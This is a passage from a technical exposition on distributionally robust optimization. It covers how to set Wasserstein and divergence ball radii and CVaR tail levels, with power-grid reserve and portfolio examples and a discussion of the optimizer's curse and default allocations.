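$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{j}\max_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_j\|\big)\Big\}.$$

Here λ is the penalty on each unit of movement. If the cost is made of straight-line pieces and $z$ has no limits, the formula reduces to the average cost in the records plus ε times the steepest slope. In the reserve problem, the steepest slope is €5,000 per megawatt for any reserve size. An operator who sets no upper limit on demand and chooses a radius of 0.2 MW therefore adds €1,000 to the stated worst-case cost and still buys 24 MW.

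In other problems the decision changes gradually. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, consider an investor who spreads money over several assets with weights $w$. Their budget, δ, is measured in squared distance, so long moves use up disproportionately more of it. The worst expected return over the ball is the average recorded return minus $\sqrt{\delta}\,\|w\|$. With ordinary Euclidean distance, $\|w\|$ is 1 for a single stock and 0.1 for an equal split among 100 stocks, so a larger radius favors spreading the money. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that an equal split across all assets becomes optimal as the radius grows without limit. In Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio, raising the budget Γ far enough had the opposite effect, moving all the money into one stock.

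As with the size $s$, enlarging either kind of ball never adds a quantity that the planner left out, such as voltage.

### The argument for covering the true distribution

Many planners set the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The records are independent draws from one distribution, and future outcomes will come from the same distribution.
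2. The radius is large enough that the ball contains this distribution for at least 95% of the samples the planner might have drawn.
3. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the true average cost of any decision is no higher than its worst average cost over the ball.
4. The planner chooses the decision whose worst average cost is lowest.

It follows that, with 95% confidence, the true average cost of the chosen decision is at most the min-max value the planner calculated. Premise 3 is true by the definition of a maximum, and the planner can make premise 4 true, so only the first two need justification. The guarantee covers all decisions at once, however complicated the cost function, which is the argument's main strength. But it applies only to average cost, and the 95% refers to random variation in the sample, not to the share of hours in which the plan will hold.

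Premise 2 needs a theorem on how far a sample usually lies from the distribution that produced it. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, reweighting balls can meet it only if the true distribution is discrete. For Wasserstein balls they give a result by Fournier and Guillin. With more than two uncertain quantities and enough records, a sufficient radius is

$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/d},$$

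where $d$ is the number of uncertain quantities, η is the permitted chance of missing the true distribution (here 5%), and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly extreme values become rare.

Because of the exponent $1/d$, this radius shrinks very slowly as records are added. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many records, which in ten dimensions is 1,024 times. An operator with 1,000 hourly records, about six weeks of data, would need 117 years of data to halve the radius. If each of the 100 feeders counts as a separate dimension, the factor is about 10³⁰. The factor grows this quickly because the records have to lie close to every place where the true distribution puts probability, and halving the spacing of a grid in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many points. A better proof would not help much, because the rate is essentially the best possible for distributions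 in general.

The theorem also requires light tails, meaning that the average of $\exp(\|Z\|^a)$ must be finite for some $a$ greater than 1. Normal distributions satisfy this condition, but exponential distributions and the power laws that analysts often fit to large financial and insurance losses do not.

Yet the operator's cost depends only on total demand, a single number. A ball of distributions for the total therefore involves only one dimension, and halving its radius takes four times the data. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar reduction in the data needed for linear prediction, where the loss depends on the predictors only through one weighted sum. In both cases, the planner can ignore most features of the distribution because they do not affect the decision.

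### The argument for covering only the right decision

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, use this idea to set the radius. They require the decision that is best under the true distribution to also be best under at least one distribution in the ball, though the ball need not contain the true distribution itself.

To apply the rule, take any candidate decision β and find the distribution closest to the records that would make β optimal. Its distance from the records is the *robust Wasserstein profile function*, $R_n(\beta)$. In linear regression, β is a list of weights for predicting an outcome $Y$ from predictors $X$. The weights are optimal for squared error when the average product of the prediction error and each predictor is zero, so

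$$R_n(\beta)=\min\big\{D(P,P_n)\;:\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-\beta^{\top}X)X\big]=0\big\}.$$

Here $P_n$ is the distribution of the $n$ records and $D$ is a transport cost, usually based on squared distance. If the budget δ is smaller than $R_n$ at the right weights, those weights are not optimal for any distribution in the ball. Blanchet and colleagues therefore set δ to the 95th percentile of $R_n$ at the right weights. They show that the min-max decision is also optimal for some distribution in the ball, so it belongs to the same 95% confidence region.

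The rule is easiest to follow for a single forecast judged by squared error, where the best forecast is the true mean μ. The smallest change to the data that makes μ optimal is to shift every record by the gap between μ and the sample mean $\bar x$, so $R_n=(\bar x-\mu)^2$. In 95% of large samples this gap is below $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where σ is the standard deviation, so that bound is the radius $\sqrt\delta$. For ten independent quantities forecast together, each with standard deviation σ, the radius is about $4.3\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The extra dimensions raise the constant, but halving the radius still takes four times the data instead of 1,024 times.

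The main application is to a common form of regression, the square-root LASSO. It minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which discourages weights that fit noise. Analysts usually find λ by trying many values on held-out data. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this regression is a distributionally robust problem in disguise, with $\lambda=\sqrt\delta$. Choosing the radius therefore also chooses the penalty. For $d$ predictors and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, under standard regularity conditions, their formula is

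$$\lambda=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, this gives 0.24 for ten predictors and 0.35 for a thousand. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the formula performed about as well as the held-out search without the repeated fitting.

Kuhn and colleagues describe results by Blanchet and Shapiro that compare the radius's effect with ordinary sampling error as the number of records $N$ grows. If the radius shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, its effect becomes negligible next to sampling error, and the plan is little different from one that trusts the records. If it shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$, the two effects are of similar size. If it shrinks more slowly, its effect outweighs sampling error. The concentration radius in ten dimensions shrinks more slowly. Leaving constants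 aside, it is 16 times the $N^{-1/2}$ scale with 1,000 records and 250 times with a million, so the plan grows more cautious relative to the remaining sampling error.

With the smaller radius, the ball may miss the true distribution, and premise 3 then no longer protects every decision. An operator who has fitted a ball to the reserve problem cannot reuse it to bound the cost of a maintenance schedule. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) likewise notes that a set built around one problem need not contain the true distribution with the stated confidence, although a planner may want to solve several problems under the same uncertainty. For a single decision with a known cost function, the case for the smaller radius is strong, because covering the true distribution is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

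### Fifty probabilities or one value

The same disagreement arises for reweighting balls, where it is easy to quantify. Suppose outcomes fall into 50 cases and the planner uses the likelihood divergence. For large samples, the radius is a chi-square quantile divided by $2N$. Covering the whole distribution means allowing for errors in all 50 probabilities, which have 49 degrees of freedom because they sum to one. The 95% quantile is then about 66. Kuhn and colleagues report Lam's result for a planner who wants to cover only the optimal value, which is the lowest average cost attainable under the true distribution. Because this is a single number, one degree of freedom is enough, and the quantile is about 3.8.

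With 1,000 records, the radius is 0.033 to cover the distribution and 0.0019 to cover the optimal value. For small radii, the worst average cost exceeds the recorded average by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost. If a plan's hourly cost has a standard deviation of €2,000, the larger radius adds about €515 to the average and the smaller adds €124. The €124 is 1.96 standard errors, the margin in an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Lam's result requires independent records and regularity conditions, and it is exact only in the limit of large samples. With 50 cases and only 60 records, neither quantile would be reliable.

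Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, interpret the radius as the rate at which the chance of disappointment falls as data accumulate, without using a confidence region. Disappointment is the event that the true average cost of the chosen decision exceeds the predicted cost. For a likelihood ball of fixed radius $r$, its chance falls roughly as $e^{-rN}$, where $N$ is the number of records. At a radius of 0.003, this exponential is 5% for 1,000 records and 0.25% for 2,000. They prove that, if the possible outcomes are finite in number and the records are independent, no other way of turning data into cost estimates and decisions achieves the same rate with less pessimistic estimates.

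As data accumulate, a shrinking radius therefore reduces the margin toward zero while keeping the chance of disappointment near its chosen level, whereas a fixed radius keeps the margin and makes disappointment increasingly rare. A planner who is very worried about being wrong may prefer the fixed radius, but must then accept the same margin even when the data leave little doubt about the true distribution.

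### Better centers and uneven balls

All these radii measure distance from the raw records. Guo points out that the coverage argument works for a ball around any estimate, as long as the ball contains the true distribution with the stated confidence. The center could therefore be a weather-based forecast of tomorrow's demand, with a second model predicting how large the radius should be that day. If the operator then simplifies the forecast, a radius equal to the sum of the two errors is enough. For example, if the forecast distribution is within 0.3 MW of the truth and the operator reduces it to 20 scenarios at a distance of 0.1 MW, a radius of 0.4 MW is enough.

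Guo proves that if the forecast is always at least as close to the truth as the records are, it requires no larger a radius than they do. The experiments covered stock-ordering problems, simulated portfolios and real financial data, with radii calibrated on held-out cases. Coverage was reliable in the controlled settings, but the learned balls were not consistently smaller, and the decisions were not consistently better. A good forecasting model may justify a smaller radius on some days, but the planner has to check that it does.

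A ball can also have the wrong shape, because a single transport budget allows all the movement of probability to be concentrated in one place. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the space of outcomes into regions and limit the movement out of each one separately. For a firm choosing where to put warehouses, for example, the outcomes are customers' locations, and separate budgets rule out a worst case in which the estimated error for the whole map goes into relocating one district's customers. In simulations the method could outperform ordinary Wasserstein balls. It has no analytical guarantee for finite samples yet, so Papagoudis and Boskos set its budgets by simulation to reach a chosen coverage over a given class of distributions.

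A planner can make the radius differ by direction by changing the transport cost. If the cost of moving probability toward higher demand is half the cost of moving it toward lower demand, the same budget allows probability to move twice as far upward as downward. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen recommend treating the cost function as a modeling tool, and point to examples in which a cost suited to the problem improved out-of-sample results. The drawback is that the planner must also justify the numbers used to set these costs.

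### A radius for a changing world

Hourly demand records violate the independence assumption because a hot hour usually follows another hot hour. If each hour's demand has a correlation of 0.9 with the next and the correlation decays geometrically, 1,000 hours of records estimate the average about as precisely as 53 independent ones. The profile radius for a forecast of that average must then be 4.4 times as large as it would be if the hours were independent. A planner can make this correction if the pattern of dependence is stable enough to estimate. Kuhn and colleagues cite extensions of the fixed-radius results to some processes of this kind.

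A change in the distribution itself is harder to handle. The distance from the records to the future distribution has two parts:

$$W_1(P_{\text{future}},\hat P_N)\ \le\ W_1(P_{\text{future}},P_{\text{past}})+W_1(P_{\text{past}},\hat P_N).$$

The concentration radius bounds the second part, which shrinks as records accumulate. The first part is the change in the world, which more records from the past do not reduce. If new heat pumps raise average demand by 2 MW, the future distribution is at least 2 MW from the past one. If an operator has a million old records and a radius of 0.1 MW, the ball almost certainly excludes the future distribution. The profile radius has the same weakness because it also shrinks toward zero around a decision that was right for the past.

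When the distribution changes over time, the radius therefore needs an allowance for drift as well as one for sampling error. Validation on recent data, bootstrap resampling and conformal calibration can help set the allowance for sampling error. Their ordinary guarantees assume that the future resembles the data, and Guo notes that the versions adapted to drift have different guarantees. To set the allowance for drift, the operator can measure how far demand has moved from one year to the next, but ten years of hourly records contain only nine such changes.

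## The tail level in conditional value-at-risk

An operator that trusts its demand distribution does not need a radius, but it may still want more protection than minimizing average cost provides, because a long blackout can do harm that a small expected loss per hour does not reflect. Minimizing conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of the average adds protection, and the protection increases as the tail level α falls.

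### Value-at-risk and CVaR

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) at level α is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. People in finance usually quote 1 − α, so their "97.5%" means an α of 2.5%. Suppose ten losses are equally likely: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 20 and 60 thousand euros. Their average is 12 thousand euros.

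| Tail level α | VaR (€ thousand) | CVaR (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 21 |
| 20% | 11 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 60 |

At α = 25%, the tail contains the two largest losses and half of the third, so CVaR is (60 + 20 + 0.5 × 11) / 2.5 = 34.2.

VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond its threshold. If the largest loss were 600 instead of 60, VaR at 20% would still be 11, while CVaR would rise from 40 to 310. VaR can also penalize diversification. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing €100, each has a VaR of zero at α = 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of €100. The pair's CVaR is €103, less than the €160 sum of the separate loans' CVaRs.

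CVaR became practical for large problems through a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\tau}\Big\{\tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\tau,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Raising τ by €1 adds €1 to the first term and reduces the second by $P(L>\tau)/\alpha$. The two effects balance where the loss exceeds τ with probability α, so VaR is a minimizer. For the ten losses at α = 20%, setting τ to 11 gives 11 + 5 × (9 + 49)/10 = 40, as in the table. A τ of 8 gives 41.5 and a τ of 30 gives 45. Because the formula is a minimization, a planner can search over τ and the decision together, without first identifying the tail outcomes. With recorded scenarios and a piecewise-linear cost, the problem is a linear program.

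The operator with 100 feeders and coin-toss odds minimizes average cost by buying reserve until the chance of needing more falls below 1 in 500. Minimizing CVaR instead multiplies the weight on the shortage hours by 1/α, which lowers that threshold to α/500. The best reserve rises from 28 MW for average cost to 36 MW at α = 5% and 40 MW at α = 1%. The operator would buy Soyster's 100 MW only if α were below about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. All of these figures depend on the coin-toss odds.

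### The tail level as the size of an ambiguity set

CVaR is one of the risk measures that can be rewritten as a worst-case average. Bertsimas and colleagues give this dual form for outcomes $\ell_i$ with probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i\;:\;\sum_i q_i=1,\ \ 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

The maximum is taken over every distribution that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 20%, that factor is five, so the probability of each of the ten losses can rise from 10% to at most 50%. The worst distribution puts 50% on the loss of 60 and 50% on the loss of 20, so the average loss is again 40. A planner who minimizes CVaR at 20% therefore makes the same choice as one who minimizes the worst-case average loss, assuming that any outcome's probability may be understated by up to a factor of five.

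The tail level determines the size of an ambiguity set. At α = 100%, the set contains only the estimated distribution. It grows as α falls, and near zero it allows all the probability to fall on the worst outcome on the list. Like a relative-entropy ball, it never includes an outcome outside the list. An operator with 100 recorded hours and a largest recorded excess of 24 MW buys 24 MW of reserve at every tail level.

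*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extends this correspondence to all *coherent* risk measures. One condition for coherence is that the combined risk of two positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, as the two loans show. According to the paper, critics of robust optimization often call its uncertainty sets arbitrary. The correspondence partly answers this criticism, because a planner who can defend a risk measure can derive the set from it, although the planner must still defend the value of α.

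If a portfolio investor has 300 monthly returns and sets α to 5%, then by Bertsimas and colleagues' result the derived set consists of all averages of the returns from 15 of those months, and all mixtures of those averages. The set depends heavily on the recorded returns. In their portfolio test, random disturbances of up to 5% in the returns severely distorted the results of the tail-level portfolios.

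The budget Γ has a tail level hidden inside it. In the protection function, the fractions $z_j$ of the largest effects $w_j$ add up to Γ, and none exceeds 1. Dividing each fraction by Γ gives weights that add up to 1, none larger than 1/Γ. If the $n$ quantities are treated as equally likely outcomes, these are exactly the weights that the dual form allows at a tail level of Γ/n. Therefore

$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\Gamma\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_{\Gamma/n}(w_1,\dots,w_n).$$

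In the factory city, with its ten large feeders and 90 small ones, a Γ of 24.3 corresponds to a tail level of 24.3%. The worst 24.3 feeders deviate by 2.56 MW on average, and 24.3 times 2.56 is the 62 MW reserve found earlier. The 24.3% is a share of feeders, not of hours, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Raising Γ raises the tail level and lowers the average deviation, but total protection still grows because that average is multiplied by a larger Γ.

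### How few observations carry the estimate

An estimate of CVaR at level α from $N$ records averages the worst α$N$ or so. At α = 1%, a thousand trading days, or about four years, leave ten observations in the tail. Lowering α from 5% to 1% requires five times as many records to keep the same number in the tail.

Ten observations might be enough if they were all similar, but financial losses have heavy tails. In a common model, the probability of a loss larger than $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-\zeta}$, where ζ is the *tail index* and a lower ζ means a heavier tail. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, derive the standard error of the CVaR estimate for large samples. As a fraction of the true value, it is

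$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\zeta-1)}{\zeta^2(\zeta-2)\,\alpha N}}\,,\qquad \zeta>2.$$

For ten tail observations, the formula gives 10% at a tail index of 5 and 31% at 2.5. It does not apply at an index of 2 or below, because the variance is infinite. Danielsson and Zhou estimated the index for a large set of US stocks and found an average of 3.3, with a range from 1.7 to 5.8.

They also simulated 20 million samples for each of several cases. The table shows the range containing the middle 99% of the CVaR estimates, as multiples of the true value.

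| Records | Tail index | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 2.5 | 0.68 to 1.76 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 1,000 days | 2.5 | 0.80 to 1.39 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 1,000 days | 5 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.75 to 1.40 |
| 50 years | 2.5 | 0.93 to 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

The ranges are lopsided because many samples miss the rare largest losses, while a sample that includes one gives an estimate that is far too high. These simulations assume that daily losses are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, so estimates from real data are likely to be worse.

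VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that CVaR needs a larger sample for the same accuracy, and Danielsson and Zhou calculate that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is at least twice that of a VaR estimate at the same tail level. Danielsson and Zhou suggest that when losses follow a power law, a risk manager can just as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant, which is about 1.4 for a tail index of 3.3. This requires less data, but the multiplier depends on an assumption about losses beyond the threshold, which are the losses the manager wanted CVaR to measure.

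Optimization makes the problem worse, because an investor choosing among 50 stocks with only ten tail days can often find a mix that happened to do well on those days. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how many records such an investor needs for a given accuracy, and found that the required samples were unrealistically large for any reasonable number of assets and tail level.

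### Extrapolating into the tail

Extreme-value theory offers a way to use more of the data. The analyst picks a threshold $u$ below the VaR, so that more records exceed it, and fits a curve called the *generalized Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which they do. For most common distributions, this curve describes the excesses well if the threshold is high enough. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give the resulting estimate as

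$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{P(L>u)}{\alpha}.$$

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the fit, and ξ is 1/ζ for a power-law tail. The ratio $s$ measures how far the analyst is extrapolating.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 daily losses exceed 2%, and the fit gives σ = 1% and ξ = 0.3. The estimated CVaR is 8.2% at α = 1% and 17.6% at α = 0.1%, where a plain average would use only one day's loss. But with 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13. Varying ξ from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the estimate from 6.9% to 10.0% at α = 1%, and from 12.7% to 25.8% at α = 0.1%. The formula gives an estimate for any α, however small, so the analyst has to decide how small α can be before the extrapolation is no longer credible.

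The analyst must also choose the threshold. If it is too high, few records exceed it and the estimate is unstable, and if it is too low, the curve fits badly and the estimate is biased. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for this bias, which lets the analyst use a lower threshold and so more of the data. In their experiments, the corrected estimator improved considerably on competing ones. No correction helps when ξ is 1 or more, because the true CVaR is then infinite at every tail level, although the average of any recorded tail is finite. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) applies the same kind of extrapolation to choosing between actions when few tail outcomes are available for each.

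Danielsson and Zhou examine a simpler shortcut of estimating risk at a milder level and scaling it up. Under a power law, moving from 10% to 1% multiplies VaR and CVaR by $10^{1/\zeta}$, or about 2 for a tail index $\zeta$ of 3.3. The estimate then uses 100 of the 1,000 days instead of ten, but an error in the tail index changes the multiplier. It is 2.5 for an index of 2.5 and 1.6 for an index of 5.

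### Adding a radius to a tail level

A planner who doubts the estimated distribution may surround it with a Wasserstein ball and minimize the worst CVaR over the ball. Suppose the loss moves one for one with the uncertain quantity $Z$, which has no upper limit, and the radius ε measures average distance moved (the order-1 distance used so far). A result that Kuhn and colleagues prove for a wider class of risk measures then reduces to

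$$\max_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha(Z)=\mathrm{CVaR}^{\hat P}_\alpha(Z)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

The radius limits the average movement over all outcomes, but CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of them. The worst-case distribution therefore puts all of the movement in that fraction. With a radius of 0.5 MW and α = 1%, it can move the worst 1% of hours by 50 MW each, because 1% of 50 MW is 0.5 MW.

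Suppose the grid operator holds reserve equal to the CVaR of excess demand, which keeps the chance of a shortage at or below α if the odds are right. Under the coin-toss odds, the reserve is 27 MW at α = 1%. Adding a radius of 0.5 MW, small beside a possible excess of 100 MW, raises it to 77 MW. The same radius would add 10 MW at α = 5%, and 0.5 MW if the reserve were set to the plain average.

The interaction is just as strong when the operator minimizes cost. When the operator with 100 recorded hours minimized average cost, the reserve jumped from 24 MW to 100 MW at a radius of 0.152 MW. If the operator minimizes CVaR instead, the jump occurs at α times that radius, so at α = 1%, a radius of about 1.5 kW is enough to restore Soyster's full protection.

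*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives the added term for a portfolio as ε/α times a norm of the portfolio weights, so the term also depends on the holdings. Yadav and Mehra (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, tested such portfolios on 90 London stocks over 13 years, with α at 5% and an objective that combined CVaR with expected return. Their norm is the largest single weight, so a radius of 0.005 adds 10 percentage points to the daily CVaR of a one-stock portfolio. With a radius of zero, the portfolio was spread over the equivalent of about four stocks and earned 21.2% a year, with a realized daily CVaR of 2.8%. With the radius of 0.005, it was spread over the equivalent of about 19 and earned 7.2%, with a CVaR of 1.9%. Equal weights in all 90 stocks earned 9.5%, with a CVaR of 2.3%. The returns are probably overstated,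 since the sample contains only companies that were in the index at the end of the period.

The factor 1/α depends on how the radius measures distance. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) includes the order-∞ distance, which limits how far each outcome may move rather than the average movement. With this distance, a radius of 0.5 MW adds 0.5 MW to the CVaR at every tail level. With the order-2 distance, which is based on squared movements, a radius of $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon/\sqrt\alpha$, so 0.5 MW adds 5 MW at α = 1%. For $N$ recorded scenarios, *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems* (2023) gives a version in which the multiplier reaches $N$ at α = 1/N and stays there as α falls further.

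The extra 50 MW is arithmetically correct. Two distributions a distance ε apart can have CVaRs that differ by ε/α, and *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) uses the same 1/α factor to bound estimation error. If the true distribution could be any of those within 0.5 MW of the estimate, the true CVaR could be 50 MW higher. But a planner may have chosen an α of 1% because the odds seemed unreliable, and the dual form shows that this choice already allows any recorded outcome to be 100 times as likely as estimated. Adding a radius for the same reason duplicates part of that protection.

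An operator therefore has to choose the radius ε and the tail level α together, starting from the ratio ε/α. If it is willing to hold 10 MW of reserve against errors in the distribution, it can use a radius of 0.5 MW at α = 5%, but only 0.1 MW at α = 1%. If its records don't justify a radius as small as 0.1 MW, it has to hold more reserve, accept a larger α, or justify using a distance that rules out such long moves of probability.

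## What goes wrong when the size is too small or too large

A planner who sets the size too small relies on estimates that contain errors, while one who sets it too large can make a decision that doesn't depend on the estimates at all. Either mistake can happen with the budget Γ, the radius or the tail level.

### Picking the luckiest error

Suppose the grid operator compares ten reserve contracts that will each cost €1,000. Its cost estimates are right on average, but each has a standard error of €100. The operator signs the contract with the lowest estimate. On average that estimate is €846, so the operator should expect to pay €154 more than planned. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to this disappointment even when no single estimate is biased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, from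 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options to 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $c$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$\tilde v_c-v_c\ \ge\ \tilde v_c-v_b\ \ge\ \tilde v_b-v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds $v_b$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $\tilde v_c$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages at least zero.

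The optimizer's curse weakens as one option becomes clearly better, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors. In that case, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all the estimates share, such as a mistake in a common demand forecast, do less damage because they don't favor one option over another.

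In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the planner combines each estimate with a prior expectation and ranks the options by the result. This removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the necessary distributions. A robust planner can instead subtract $h$ standard errors from every estimate, where $h$ sets the size of the uncertainty budget. This lowers the forecasts but changes the choice only when some estimates are more uncertain than others. For example, the planner prefers an option estimated at 100 with a standard error of 30 to one estimated at 90 with a standard error of 10 only if $h$ is below one half.

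The best solution to a linear program usually lies exactly on the limit of several constraints. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how small data errors affect such solutions in 90 problems from the NETLIB library. They treated round-number coefficients and those in equality constraints as exact, and changed the rest at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its required value.

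One constraint in PILOT4, the problem that Bertsimas and Sim later used, shows how such small errors can cause large violations. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, that sum is the difference between an exactly known term of about 105,000 and uncertain terms that add up to almost as much. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain terms is about 105, or 450% of the requirement. Even random errors broke the constraint half the time, because the solution left no slack.

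Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) found in *Robust optimization* that guarding against errors of 0.1% never worsened the optimal value of a NETLIB problem by more than 1%. Bertsimas and Sim found a 7% loss on PILOT4 because they allowed errors twenty times as large.

### Just outside the set

A robust guarantee has the form "if the outcome lies in the set, the cost is at most this much." It does not limit the cost of an outcome even slightly outside the set. Suppose two cities each plan for an excess of up to 20 MW and buy 20 MW of reserve, so their plans carry the same guarantee. When the excess reaches 21 MW, the first city disconnects 1 MW of customers, at a cost of €5,000. In the second city, any shortage trips the main breaker and everyone loses power.

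Some decisions still work when errors fall well outside the uncertainty set they were designed for. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing each ring's amplification to minimize the signal from unwanted directions. With no errors, the unprotected design let through a level of 0.018. With random errors of 0.1% in the amplifications, the level in 100 trials ranged from 97 to 536, at least 5,000 times the design value. They then built two designs to withstand errors of 0.1%, and both still worked with errors of 2%. The guarantee didn't cover errors that large, so they found this by simulating them, and a planner who wants to know how a decision fails needs to do the same.

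Alternatively, the planner can formulate the problem to control results outside the set as well. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* describes a family of "globalized" methods that try to do this. A typical version lets a constraint's violation grow only in proportion to the outcome's distance from the set. The operator of the second city would find that no reserve below the largest possible excess meets such a condition, which is useful to know before choosing 20 MW. The planner also has to choose the permitted rate of growth.

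### Guarantees without content, and problems without solutions

If the uncertainty set is too large, the guarantee can be true but useless. In an example from the same paper, a firm places a hub to serve customers whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from it. If the customers live in a disc with a radius of 100 km, a Wasserstein ball of radius 200 km around the firm's customer records contains every possible distribution of customers in the disc. The min-max hub is then at the center of the disc, wherever the recorded customers live. The guarantee is an average squared distance of at most 10,000 km², which the firm could have worked out without any records, since nobody in the disc lives more than 100 km from its center.

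Even a ball with a radius of 1 km gives a guaranteed figure of at least 50 km², however tightly the customers cluster. That minimum rises to 500 km² if the disc is ten times as wide. Sets become this large when the planner insists on a proven error bound and the only one available for the prediction is very loose. The paper calls such predictions "wild" and includes much of modern machine learning among them. They are often accurate in practice, but their proven error bounds are many times larger than their usual errors.

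Enlarging the set can also leave no permissible decision, because each added case rules out the decisions that fail in it. Suppose the operator must avoid shortages in every hour of its set, and the market has only 40 MW of reserve for sale. For any $s$ above 40, the solver reports that the problem has no solution. Buying all 40 MW would leave a shortage in only about one hour in 62,000 under the coin-toss odds, but the solver's report doesn't identify that plan. In practice the operator would probably reduce $s$ until the solver found a solution, so the amount of reserve for sale would determine the level of protection.

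### Retreat to a default

In the hub example, the firm's decision moved to a point that its data did not influence. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove a result of this kind for portfolios. For a broad class of risk measures, including CVaR, the worst risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius κ is

$$\text{risk under the estimate}\;+\;C\,\kappa\,\|w\|,$$

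where $w$ is the list of portfolio weights and $C$ depends on the risk measure. The data affect only the first term, and the second, which favors equal weights, dominates as κ grows.

Suppose an investor who cares only about expected return chooses between two assets with estimated returns of 8% and 4%. With Euclidean distance, $C$ is 1. At a radius of 4 percentage points, the investor still puts everything into the first asset. The first asset's share falls to 65% at 10 points and 53% at 50 points, where the estimates have almost no effect on the allocation.

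Equal weighting may be an acceptable default, although Pflug and colleagues do not recommend it in general. They cite tests in which none of several more elaborate strategies consistently beat it, and they suggest that inaccurate models of returns explain its success. The equal-weighting result treats errors in every asset alike. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that an investor can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately, and a ball that treats everything as equally uncertain makes no use of that knowledge.

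The default also depends on the set. Pflug and colleagues note that their proof does not guarantee equal weights for Kullback-Leibler balls, and in Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio a Γ above 41 moved all the money into one stock. Adding a safe option changes the default too. An investor who can also hold cash at a guaranteed 2% holds only cash once the radius exceeds 6.3 points. *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite for donors, that doing nothing is only one of $N$ options and deserves only a $1/N$ share. That follows if the results of doing nothing are as uncertain as those of acting. If the model treats inaction as safe, inaction becomes the best choice under the model once the set is large enough, and a robot planned this way may stop moving.

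### Size and shape

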